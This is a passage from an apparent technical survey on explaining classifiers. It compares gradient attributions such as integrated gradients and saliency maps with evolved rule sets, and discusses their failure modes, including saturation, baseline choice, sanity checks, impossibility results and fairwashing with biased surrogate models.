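The derivative for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay the same. In the running example, f depends only on the sum x1 + x2, so both features have the same derivative, 10f(1 − f). At (0.5, 0.5), on the border between the classes, the derivative is 2.5, so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.025. At (0.9, 0.9), the output is 0.9997 and the derivative is about 0.003, so the same increase in x1 raises the output by only about 0.00003.

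At (0.9, 0.9), x1 has a low score but still matters, because lowering x1 to 0.05 would change the class. The derivative is small because the sigmoid flattens out near 1. One remedy is to differentiate the number inside the sigmoid, 10(x1 + x2 − 1), which has a derivative of 10 everywhere. Work on language models often does the same with the logit, a word's score before the model turns it into a probability.

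A neural network computes its output layer by layer in a forward pass. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, giving the output's derivative with respect to every input feature at once. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used these derivatives to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect a class's score. They also used the maps as a starting point for separating an object from its background.

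These maps are often noisy. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common refinements. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their maps. Grad-CAM pools gradients across the network's internal feature channels, which gives a map of regions instead of single pixels.

### Dividing the output among the features

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives a score called gradient times input. In a linear model, this score equals the amount the feature adds to the output. In the running example, each feature's score at (0.9, 0.9) is 0.9 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.003, so the scores account for almost none of an output near 1.

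Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single feature. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although nothing else could have raised the output. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of information. It collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

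IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. In the running example, five steps from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9) give the following gradients.

| Point on the line | Derivative for each feature |
|---|---|
| (0.18, 0.18) | 0.017 |
| (0.36, 0.36) | 0.540 |
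| (0.54, 0.54) | 2.139 |
| (0.72, 0.72) | 0.120 |
| (0.90, 0.90) | 0.003 |

The average is 0.564, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives each feature a score of 0.51. The exact integral gives 0.50. Nearly all of the score comes from the part of the line near the border, where the output rises.

The exact scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate from the baseline to the input gives the total change. In the example, the output rises by 0.9996, while the five-step scores sum to 1.015, an error of 1.5%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this comparison to check whether the number of steps is sufficient. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error below 5%, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

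The baseline determines what the scores account for. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5, each feature gets 0.25 instead of 0.50. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for image models and a list of zeros for text, and advised choosing a baseline with an output near zero. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and presents four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

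LIME and SHAP also score features, but they are not generally gradient methods, because both need only the model's outputs. SHAP averages what a feature adds to the output over the different orders in which features could be added. Some versions use gradients to run faster on neural networks.

SHAP's scores can also differ from those of integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley calculation behind SHAP with integrated gradients, their own method, on a model that outputs the smaller of x1 and x2. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 the whole score of 1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. It gives each feature 0.5, because the output rises only when the second feature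 is switched, and either feature can be second.

### Gradient methods in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work applies gradients to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. These models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers differentiate the output with respect to these numbers and combine the results into one score per token.

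Liu and colleagues tested their method on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They first choose a single quantity to explain, such as the logit of one word or the model's confidence, so that one backward pass scores all tokens. Computing every derivative of the model's final internal state would take one backward pass for each number in that state, often thousands. In one example, where LLaMA-3.2 completes a description of a person, the scores trace the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to the words "the South".

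Gradients can also score parts inside the model, such as individual neurons. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran gradient times input and integrated gradients on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods multiply each gradient by the difference between a component's activity on the actual input and on a contrasting one. A direct test would replace one component's activity at a time and rerun the model, which takes one forward pass per component. Testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ passes, or more than a million for 20 components.

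Gradient methods have also been applied to older transformers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists such methods for the text classifier BERT, translation models and GPT-2. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes integrated gradients as a widely used method and Captum as a common toolkit for applying it to transformers.

A good baseline for text is hard to find because a model never learns to treat a list of zeros as missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask symbol from the training of its model, Steerling, as its baseline. Steerling is a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked words, so the symbol already represents missing information. Models that only predict the next token have no such symbol.

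### Two explanations of one prediction

The table shows how each method explains why the classifier in the running example assigns (0.9, 0.9) to class 1. The rule is the best single two-condition rule from the earlier sections.

| Explanation | Result at (0.9, 0.9) | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.003 for each feature | A small change to either feature hardly affects the output |
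| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.50 for each feature | Both features account equally for the rise from 0 to 1 |
| Rule | IF x1 > 1/3 AND x2 > 1/3 THEN class 1 | Most inputs with both features above a third belong to class 1 |

The rule covers 44% of the unit square and matches the classifier on 87.5% of that area. It gives a rough idea of how far x1 can fall before the class changes. Its limit is 1/3, while the true limit with x2 at 0.9 is 0.1. Neither the gradient nor integrated gradients gives such a limit. The integrated gradients score of 0.50 for x1 is easy to misread as the effect of removing x1, but setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.73.

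The rule also shows how the features combine. Suppose another classifier predicts class 1 whenever x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5 instead of 1, with the same steepness. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) still gives each feature about 0.50 at (0.9, 0.9). But x1 = 0.9 is now enough for class 1 on its own, whereas the original classifier also needs some contribution from x2. Rules show this difference. The two rules IF x1 > 0.5 THEN class 1 and IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1, with default class 0, match the new classifier on 87.5% of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features or the network's logic.

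Rules also lose information, because they reproduce only the predicted class. If the factor 10 in the running example changes to 1, every input keeps its class and the best rules stay the same. But the output at (0.9, 0.9) falls from 0.9997 to 0.69, the derivative there rises from 0.003 to 0.21, and each feature's integrated gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.21. Someone who wants to know how confident the classifier is, or how quickly its confidence changes, learns more from the gradient.

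### What each method requires

The table compares gradient scores with rules from an evolutionary search that only queries the classifier.

| | Gradient scores | Rules from an evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Normally the model's weights | Predicted classes |
| Models | Those with a useful derivative | Any classifier |
| Scope | Usually one input | All inputs, or a region around one |
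| Main cost | One backward pass per input, or 20 to 300 for integrated gradients | Thousands of scored rule sets, once |
| Input features | Hundreds of thousands | A few dozen in most experiments so far |
| Predictions for new inputs | Only for small changes to the explained input | Yes, for any input |

A user who can see the model's numerical output can estimate its gradient without access to the weights, by changing each feature slightly in turn and querying the model again. This takes one more query than there are features, so three for the running example but 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method fails if the model returns only a class, because a tiny change almost never alters the class. Independent researchers mostly study models with public weights, such as the Llama family, partly because a customer who receives only text from a closed model cannot compute its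 gradients, though its developer can.

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, even when the user has the whole model. For example, a tree that outputs 0.9 if x1 exceeds 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the gradient does not exist. Integrated gradients also fail here. The output rises by 0.7 between (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), but the scores add up to 0 because the gradient is zero along the line. Completeness, the property that the scores sum to the change in output, is proved only for continuous outputs, and the tree's output jumps at the threshold. Random forests and XGBoost models have the same problem because they combine many such trees.

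This exclusion matters for tabular data, where tree ensembles often perform best. In the corporate default study by Fabbretti and colleagues, XGBoost had a balanced accuracy of 0.901 and a random forest 0.880, compared with 0.852 for a neural network. A bank that wanted gradient explanations would have had to use the less accurate neural network, while a rule search can explain any of the three models.

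Gradient-based explanations use the derivative of a finished classifier's output with respect to its input. Gradient boosting methods such as XGBoost instead use the gradient of the training error with respect to the model's predictions, which guides the construction of each new tree. Gradient methods that fit the thresholds of a differentiable rule model use derivatives with respect to those thresholds. Arora and colleagues use training gradients to produce an explanation. Their method uses gradient descent to train a score for every internal component, so that the highest-scoring components preserve the model's behaviour when the others are altered. The first training step gives a version of gradient times input.

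### One prediction or many

Gradients take far less computation to explain a single prediction, because they need only one backward pass, while an evolutionary search has to score thousands of rule sets. But the search needs to run only once. To explain 10,000 loan decisions with 50 steps of integrated gradients each, a bank would need 500,000 gradient calculations. The search from the earlier example would use 1,000 queries to produce one rule list that applies to all 10,000 applicants. The bank would still have no faithful explanation for the decisions on which the list and the classifier disagree.

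SHAP takes more computation as the number of features grows. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that each ordering of the features requires one model call per feature, or 10,000 calls for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, and that a good estimate needs several orderings. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* also notes that SHAP is computationally demanding on long texts.

Averaging gradients over many inputs widens their scope. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, named after the matrix of a function's derivatives, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures the average effect of a model's internal activations on its eventual outputs across many contexts. Such an average can still leave out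 information that a rule contains. In the running example, the average derivative over the unit square is 0.86 for each feature. This shows that both features matter equally and push towards class 1, but not where the border lies.

A rule set covers every input, so it is itself a model, and anyone who can query the classifier can measure how closely the rules match it on new cases. Kodavanti and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP produce no such model, and the same is true of gradient scores. They add that experts can edit evolved rules to remove a bias. However, editing the rules does not change the classifier, so the edited rules may no longer explain it.

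A gradient predicts that a small change in a feature will change the output by about the derivative times the size of the change. A user who can see the output can test this. In the running example, lowering x1 from 0.9 to 0.89 should lower the output by about 0.00003, and it does. For a drop to 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.002, but the output falls by 0.047. Integrated gradients makes no comparable prediction about other inputs. Checking that its scores sum to the change in output only confirms that the program computed the integral correctly.

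### Images, text and tables

A single pixel means little, but scores for thousands of pixels can form a picture that a person recognises at a glance. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion. A rule about fixed pixels could not express this, because lesions lie in different places in different eyes. The map of scores needs no general description of a lesion, because it only marks the lesions in one image.

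A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, so rules about text are possible. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for, and used the highest-scoring words to find new rules, which they call rule extraction. Questions with "how many" call for a number, as expected, and so do those with "total number". The scores also revealed an unwanted association between the name "charles" and yes-or-no questions. People turned the scores into rules, and the paper doesn't report the rules' fidelity. It would be easy to measure by querying the network on other questions that contain "total number" and counting how often it predicts a number.

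Such trigger words suit a task with a few fixed classes and short questions. In longer texts, the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours, and a rule would need conditions on combinations and positions. A gradient method doesn't have to search for these conditions because it scores only the words that are present. Liu and colleagues show that LLaMA-3.2 translates some words of Dante's *Inferno* one by one, while other predicted words depend on a whole phrase. The scores show this for particular lines but don't give a rule for when the model switches between the two.

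In a table of loan applicants, a column such as age means the same thing in every row, and a threshold of 25 years has a meaning outside the model. Derivatives are harder to compare because they depend on units. If a model's output rises by 0.01 per year of age and by 0.00001 per euro of income, the derivative for age is 1,000 times as large, but an extra €1,000 has the same effect as an extra year. A rule can also contain a categorical condition such as job = clerk, whereas a derivative with respect to job is undefined because there are no small steps between jobs.

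### Rules and scores on the same model

No published study appears to compare evolved rules with gradient scores on the same neural network. The closest comparisons use other kinds of scores and suggest that scores and rules can describe the same model quite differently.

Fabbretti and colleagues ranked the features of their XGBoost models with CIU, the measure of feature importance that also guided their rule search. For the model with all basic features, a firm's age and size ranked highest, and inflation, the sector's default rate and regional growth were also near the top. Of these five features, the two-rule set for this model uses only age, along with retained earnings and cash flow. For the model with past trends, two measures of how much a firm's earnings fluctuate were among the most influential features, but neither of the two printed rule sets uses them. A short rule set can use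 only a few features, whereas a ranking can include every feature that affects some predictions. The rules' balanced fidelity is about 0.85, so they fail to match many of the model's predictions, which the missing features could help explain. However, the ranking gives no thresholds, and its fidelity to the model can't be measured.

*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) also uses importance scores to guide rule construction, so that the rules rely on the same features as the opaque model. The paper notes that the result then depends on which method produced the scores, and warns that letting users choose the features may produce rules that no longer imitate the model.

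*XALIGN* (2026) displays both kinds of explanation together for tree-based models. It extracts a rule from each path of a tree and merges repeated conditions on the same feature. It then shows the rules with a heatmap. Each row of the heatmap is a feature, each column is a range of that feature's values, and the colour shows the average score in that range. The scores come from LIME and two versions of SHAP, one designed for trees. A reader could use such a display to check whether a rule's threshold lies where the scores change from negative to positive.

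### What people do with rules and scores

In their experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people either a decision tree or the weights of a linear surrogate. People who got the weights also saw each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This product is gradient times input for the surrogate, but not for the neural network it imitates. The surrogate's weights were the same for every case, while a network's gradients change with the input, so gradient scores would probably be harder to learn.

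The better format depended on the data. For mushrooms, participants who could see the weights predicted the network's answer correctly 65.6% of the time, 13 percentage points less than those who could see the tree. For wine, once the explanation was hidden, participants who had learned the weights were correct 72.3% of the time, about eight points more than those who had learned the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree suited the mushroom data because those data are less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. The earlier studies they review also conflict, with rules doing better in some and weights in others.

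Before the main experiment, 24 students thought aloud as they worked, and they reasoned differently with the decision tree than with the feature weights. With the tree, they went from one threshold to the next, and to reverse a prediction they moved a feature across a threshold. With the weights, some roughly multiplied and added the numbers, while others only noted which features were high and which way each one pushed the prediction. To reverse a prediction, one student divided the total score of 290 by the weight of 90 for a mushroom's height and concluded that the height had to fall by a little over 3.

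*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) collected users' opinions of several kinds of explanation for loan decisions. Twelve participants found the rules useful and easy to understand, and eight found feature-based explanations helpful. But twelve participants complained that the rules came without any reasoning behind them. An applicant may accept that the model rejects clerks under 25 with a low income and still want to know what justifies that rule.

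## How both kinds of explanation can mislead

An extracted rule can match a classifier's decisions for the wrong reason. Suppose a loan classifier ignores age but rejects applicants with few years in work. Most young applicants have worked only a few years, so a rule that rejects clerks under 25 can give nearly the same answers and have high fidelity. Gradient scores avoid this error because they are computed from the classifier's own formula, but they can give a low score to the feature that matters most, or change when the user picks another baseline.

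### Right answers for the wrong reason

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that even perfect fidelity does not rule this error out. In its example, two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data. The classifier predicts class 1 when x2 ≥ 0 and ignores x1. The rule IF x1 ≥ 0 THEN class 1, with default class 0, uses only the ignored feature but agrees with the classifier on every input that occurs. The rule and the classifier would disagree on an artificial input such as x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Real features are rarely equal, but if these two had different signs on 2% of the inputs, fidelity would still be 98%.

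When the features are equal, an evolutionary search that scores rules on fidelity and size gives the correct rule, IF x2 ≥ 0 THEN class 1, the same score as the wrong one, so which rule it returns is a matter of chance.

A surrogate that uses features the original model does not use can lead to a false accusation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear surrogate might need race to match the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. She prefers to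 call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

### Different rules from each run

Evolutionary search relies on chance, so two runs on the same labelled inputs can produce different rule sets if many have nearly the same fidelity. Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

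To measure the effect, a user can run the search 20 times with a new random seed each time, keep the queried inputs and settings fixed, and compare every pair of resulting rule sets. For each pair, the user can calculate the share of fresh inputs that both rule sets assign to the same class and the overlap between their features, measured as for LORE. If both have conditions on the same feature, the user can also compare the thresholds. The table does this for pairs of rules in the running example, all with default class 0.

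| IF parts of the two rules for class 1 | Fidelity of each | Same class | Feature overlap | Threshold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0.5; x2 > 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | No shared feature |
| x1 > 0.3 AND x2 > 0.4; x1 > 0.4 AND x2 > 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.1 |
| x1 > 0.5; x2 > 0.5, on inputs where x1 = x2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | No shared feature |

With two classes, the share of inputs on which two rule sets disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. The first pair reaches this limit, since each rule has an error of 0.25 and they disagree on half of the square. Two rule sets with 95% fidelity can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, but the reasons behind their predictions can still be entirely different. Someone who compared only the predictions in the last row would conclude that both runs found the same explanation.

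Local search removes some of this variation. It moves both rules in the second row to thresholds of about 1/3, where they become identical. It cannot make the first pair identical, because 0.5 is already the best threshold for each of those rules. A memetic algorithm should therefore return more consistent thresholds than plain evolution, but not necessarily more consistent features. No published study seems to have tested this on rule sets evolved to match a classifier. However, Fabbretti and colleagues printed two different but almost equally faithful rule sets for the same default model, which suggests that the problem occurs in practice.

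### Surrogates that hide a biased classifier

If many surrogates have similar fidelity, a dishonest company can pick the one that looks best. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how well this can work, using data on 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They built a classifier that uses race and gender, which all the law students they surveyed wanted to exclude. It ignores earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted to include. They then searched for rule sets that imitate the classifier, either banning conditions on unwelcome features or rewarding the use of welcome ones. They used a local search without evolution, but the same ban or reward would work in any evolutionary algorithm.

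Each of 41 law students saw either the classifier or one of three rule sets, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First rule set | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second rule set | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
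| Third rule set | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are too large for the small group sizes to explain. Six other students could ask the program for further explanations, such as how the classifier treats different races, and only one of them trusted it.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the deception. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

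(1 − β) × disagreement with the classifier + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

LaundryML scores rule lists by a weighted sum of fidelity, size and unfairness. A random forest that predicts income had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women, and LaundryML found a rule list for it with an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. For a forest that predicts reoffending, with an unfairness of 0.17, it found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.080 but a fidelity of only 74.8%. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income forest but the least important in its rule list.

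LaundryML also explained single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income forest had rejected and whose neighborhood in the data showed bias, it found a local rule list that gave the same outcome and had an unfairness of zero. A list with no rules that rejects everyone by default would also meet both conditions, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), a follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, covered four data sets and several kinds of classifier. Logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the classifier still had a fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on marketing, 90% on credit default and 81% on reoffending. Fidelity was similar for people not used in the search. A surrogate made for a neural network, with 95% fidelity, also matched three other classifiers on 93% to 95% of cases, so a company might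 keep using the same surrogate after replacing its model.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide much of a classifier's bias. If women make up a third of the applicants, a surrogate has to approve another 7.2% of them to lower an unfairness of 0.13 to 0.058. That changes only 2.4% of all decisions, so a rule set with 97.6% fidelity could conceal more than half of the bias. An auditor who can query the classifier can measure its unfairness directly, so the deception works mainly on people who see only the explanation.

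### Whether to explain an opaque classifier at all

Rudin concludes that people should use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matches 90% of a classifier's predictions is wrong about the other 10%. If it matched all of them and people could read it, nobody would need the original classifier. Lal and Mithal's complete rule lists match their networks perfectly, but they are too long to read, so they are not a counterexample to Rudin's argument.

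She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on unchanged data, whereas reading the results and correcting the data improved predictions significantly. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. An exact algorithm called CORELS found the list in under a minute. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

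Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build. Her advice also does not help explain a classifier already in use. Someone who was refused a loan last year wants the reasons for that decision, which a new model cannot provide.

The opaque classifier may also be more accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani give this as the usual reason for using one, and in the study of corporate default, XGBoost was far more accurate than logistic regression. That comparison is weak evidence about the best readable model, since logistic regression is only one candidate. NeuroRule's medical results support Rudin's position, because its evolved rules were often about as accurate as the network, and in those cases a hospital could use the rules instead.

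A third difficulty is that outside auditors can only study the model that exists. Aïvodji and colleagues point out in *Fairwashing* that building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it. Rudin suggests regulations that would ban opaque models from certain decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

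### Saturation and the choice of baseline

In the example with two equal features, a smooth version of the classifier has a derivative of exactly zero for the feature it ignores. The gradient therefore shows that the rule gives a false reason, which can't be seen from the rule alone. Gradients fail in other situations, such as saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero.

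Saturation can put features in the wrong order. Take the model

g = 0.8 × sigmoid(10(x1 − 0.5)) + 0.2 × x2

at the input (0.95, 0.95). The derivative is 0.087 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, so x2 appears more than twice as important. But setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.79, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by only 0.19. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives exactly these two drops as scores, because g is a sum of separate terms for x1 and x2.

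A drawback of integrated gradients is that its scores depend on the choice of baseline. The method multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the black fur of a cat gets no score, however much the network relies on it. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent explanations.

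*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how the choice of baseline affects the quality of attribution maps for 500 photographs, where a higher score is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method varied much less, between 0.314 and 0.345. A common remedy, which *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, is to average the attribution scores over many baselines drawn from the data. Averaging the data into one baseline is riskier because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns, the mean state of a physical system may never occur.

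Even a change of units can alter the scores. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding a constant to the input changed some saliency maps although the network's output stayed the same. For example, a network could receive a temperature of 20 °C as 293 K, with its first layer adjusted to compensate. The gradient is the same in both versions, but gradient times input is almost 15 times as large in kelvins. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zero means the freezing point of water in Celsius and absolute zero in kelvins. A rule with a threshold of 20 °C means the same thing with the threshold written as 293 K.

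### Maps that survive random weights

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them.

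The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

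After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its scores no longer matched those in the original map. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, and even random gradients produce a picture of the bird when multiplied by its pixels. A viewer who looks only at the shape could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

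Later work questioned how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The outcome also depends on how researchers compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 means the same pattern) to the original after full randomisation. But the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance.

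Other 2026 experiments mostly agree with Adebayo and colleagues about plain gradients. *Playing the network backward* (2026) finds them among the methods most sensitive to randomised weights, in convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, but cautions that this sensitivity does not make them faithful. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomising layers changed the maps moderately or strongly, but scrambling the pixels, which destroys the objects in an image, hardly changed most gradient-based maps.

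Rules from a fidelity search should pass this test easily, because the search fits them to the network's answers, and those answers change when the weights are random. The search can still confuse correlated features even when its rules pass.

### What feature scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on integrated gradients, SHAP and every other method that is complete and linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model.

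When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal F(x) − F(x′), regardless of how the model behaves near x. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.6 at the input, while another's climbs to 0.9 halfway and then falls back to 0.6. The feature's score is 0.6 in both models, but increasing the feature further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. An applicant who treats the score as advice to increase the feature would hurt their chances with the second model.

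The theorem extends this to many features. If the type of model is flexible enough, as ReLU networks usually are, then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Therefore, no way of interpreting the scores can beat random guessing on every such model. This limit does not apply to the plain gradient when the changes to the input are small enough.

The worst case may not be typical of trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it used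 single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, for correlated features. Networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate but rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking of features by importance can change when a network is retrained. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about some networks or leave the order of the pair open. The result does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single fixed network.

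### Checks for rules and scores

| Check | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on held-out inputs, overall and by subgroup | The rules match the classifier's answers in every group tested | Whether the classifier uses the same features |
| New inputs inside a rule's region | The classifier usually gives the rule's class there | Whether each condition is necessary |
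| Moving a feature across a rule's threshold | The classifier responds to that feature | Whether its response begins at that threshold |
| Repeating the search with new seeds | The rules do not depend on luck in the search | Whether they are right, since all runs may share an error |
| Changing the features with the highest scores | The output depends on these features together | How the features combine |
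| Randomising the network's weights | The scores depend on what the network learned | Whether they describe it correctly |

For subgroups, the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In the calculation about hidden bias, fidelity is 97.6% overall and 92.8% among women, and every error turns a rejection into an approval. The lower fidelity among women could go unnoticed in a small sample, because a fidelity of 92.8% measured on 50 women has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

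A user can test a rule directly by changing a feature it uses and checking whether the classifier's predictions change. In the running example, the best two-condition rule predicts class 1 when both features exceed 1/3. The classifier assigns 12.5% of random inputs in this region to class 0. If the user keeps x2 and redraws x1 between 0 and 1/3, the share rises to 75%. It would have stayed at 12.5% if the classifier had ignored x1, so x1 affects the classifier's predictions. This test also shows that the rule in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example is misleading, but only with inputs that break the correlation, which may be unrealistic.

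Repeating a gradient calculation usually gives the same numbers, so it is more useful to change the baseline, add a little noise to the input or retrain the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes insertion curves, which test the scores themselves. The program starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of their scores, and records the network's output. If the scores are faithful, the output should rise quickly, and certainly faster than when the pixels are restored in random order. However, partly blurred images may differ from anything in the training data.

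To answer a specific question about a classifier, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying it repeatedly instead of using scores. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a classifier reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. By their formula, a single feature needs only five queries, so checking one condition of a short rule set takes very little work.
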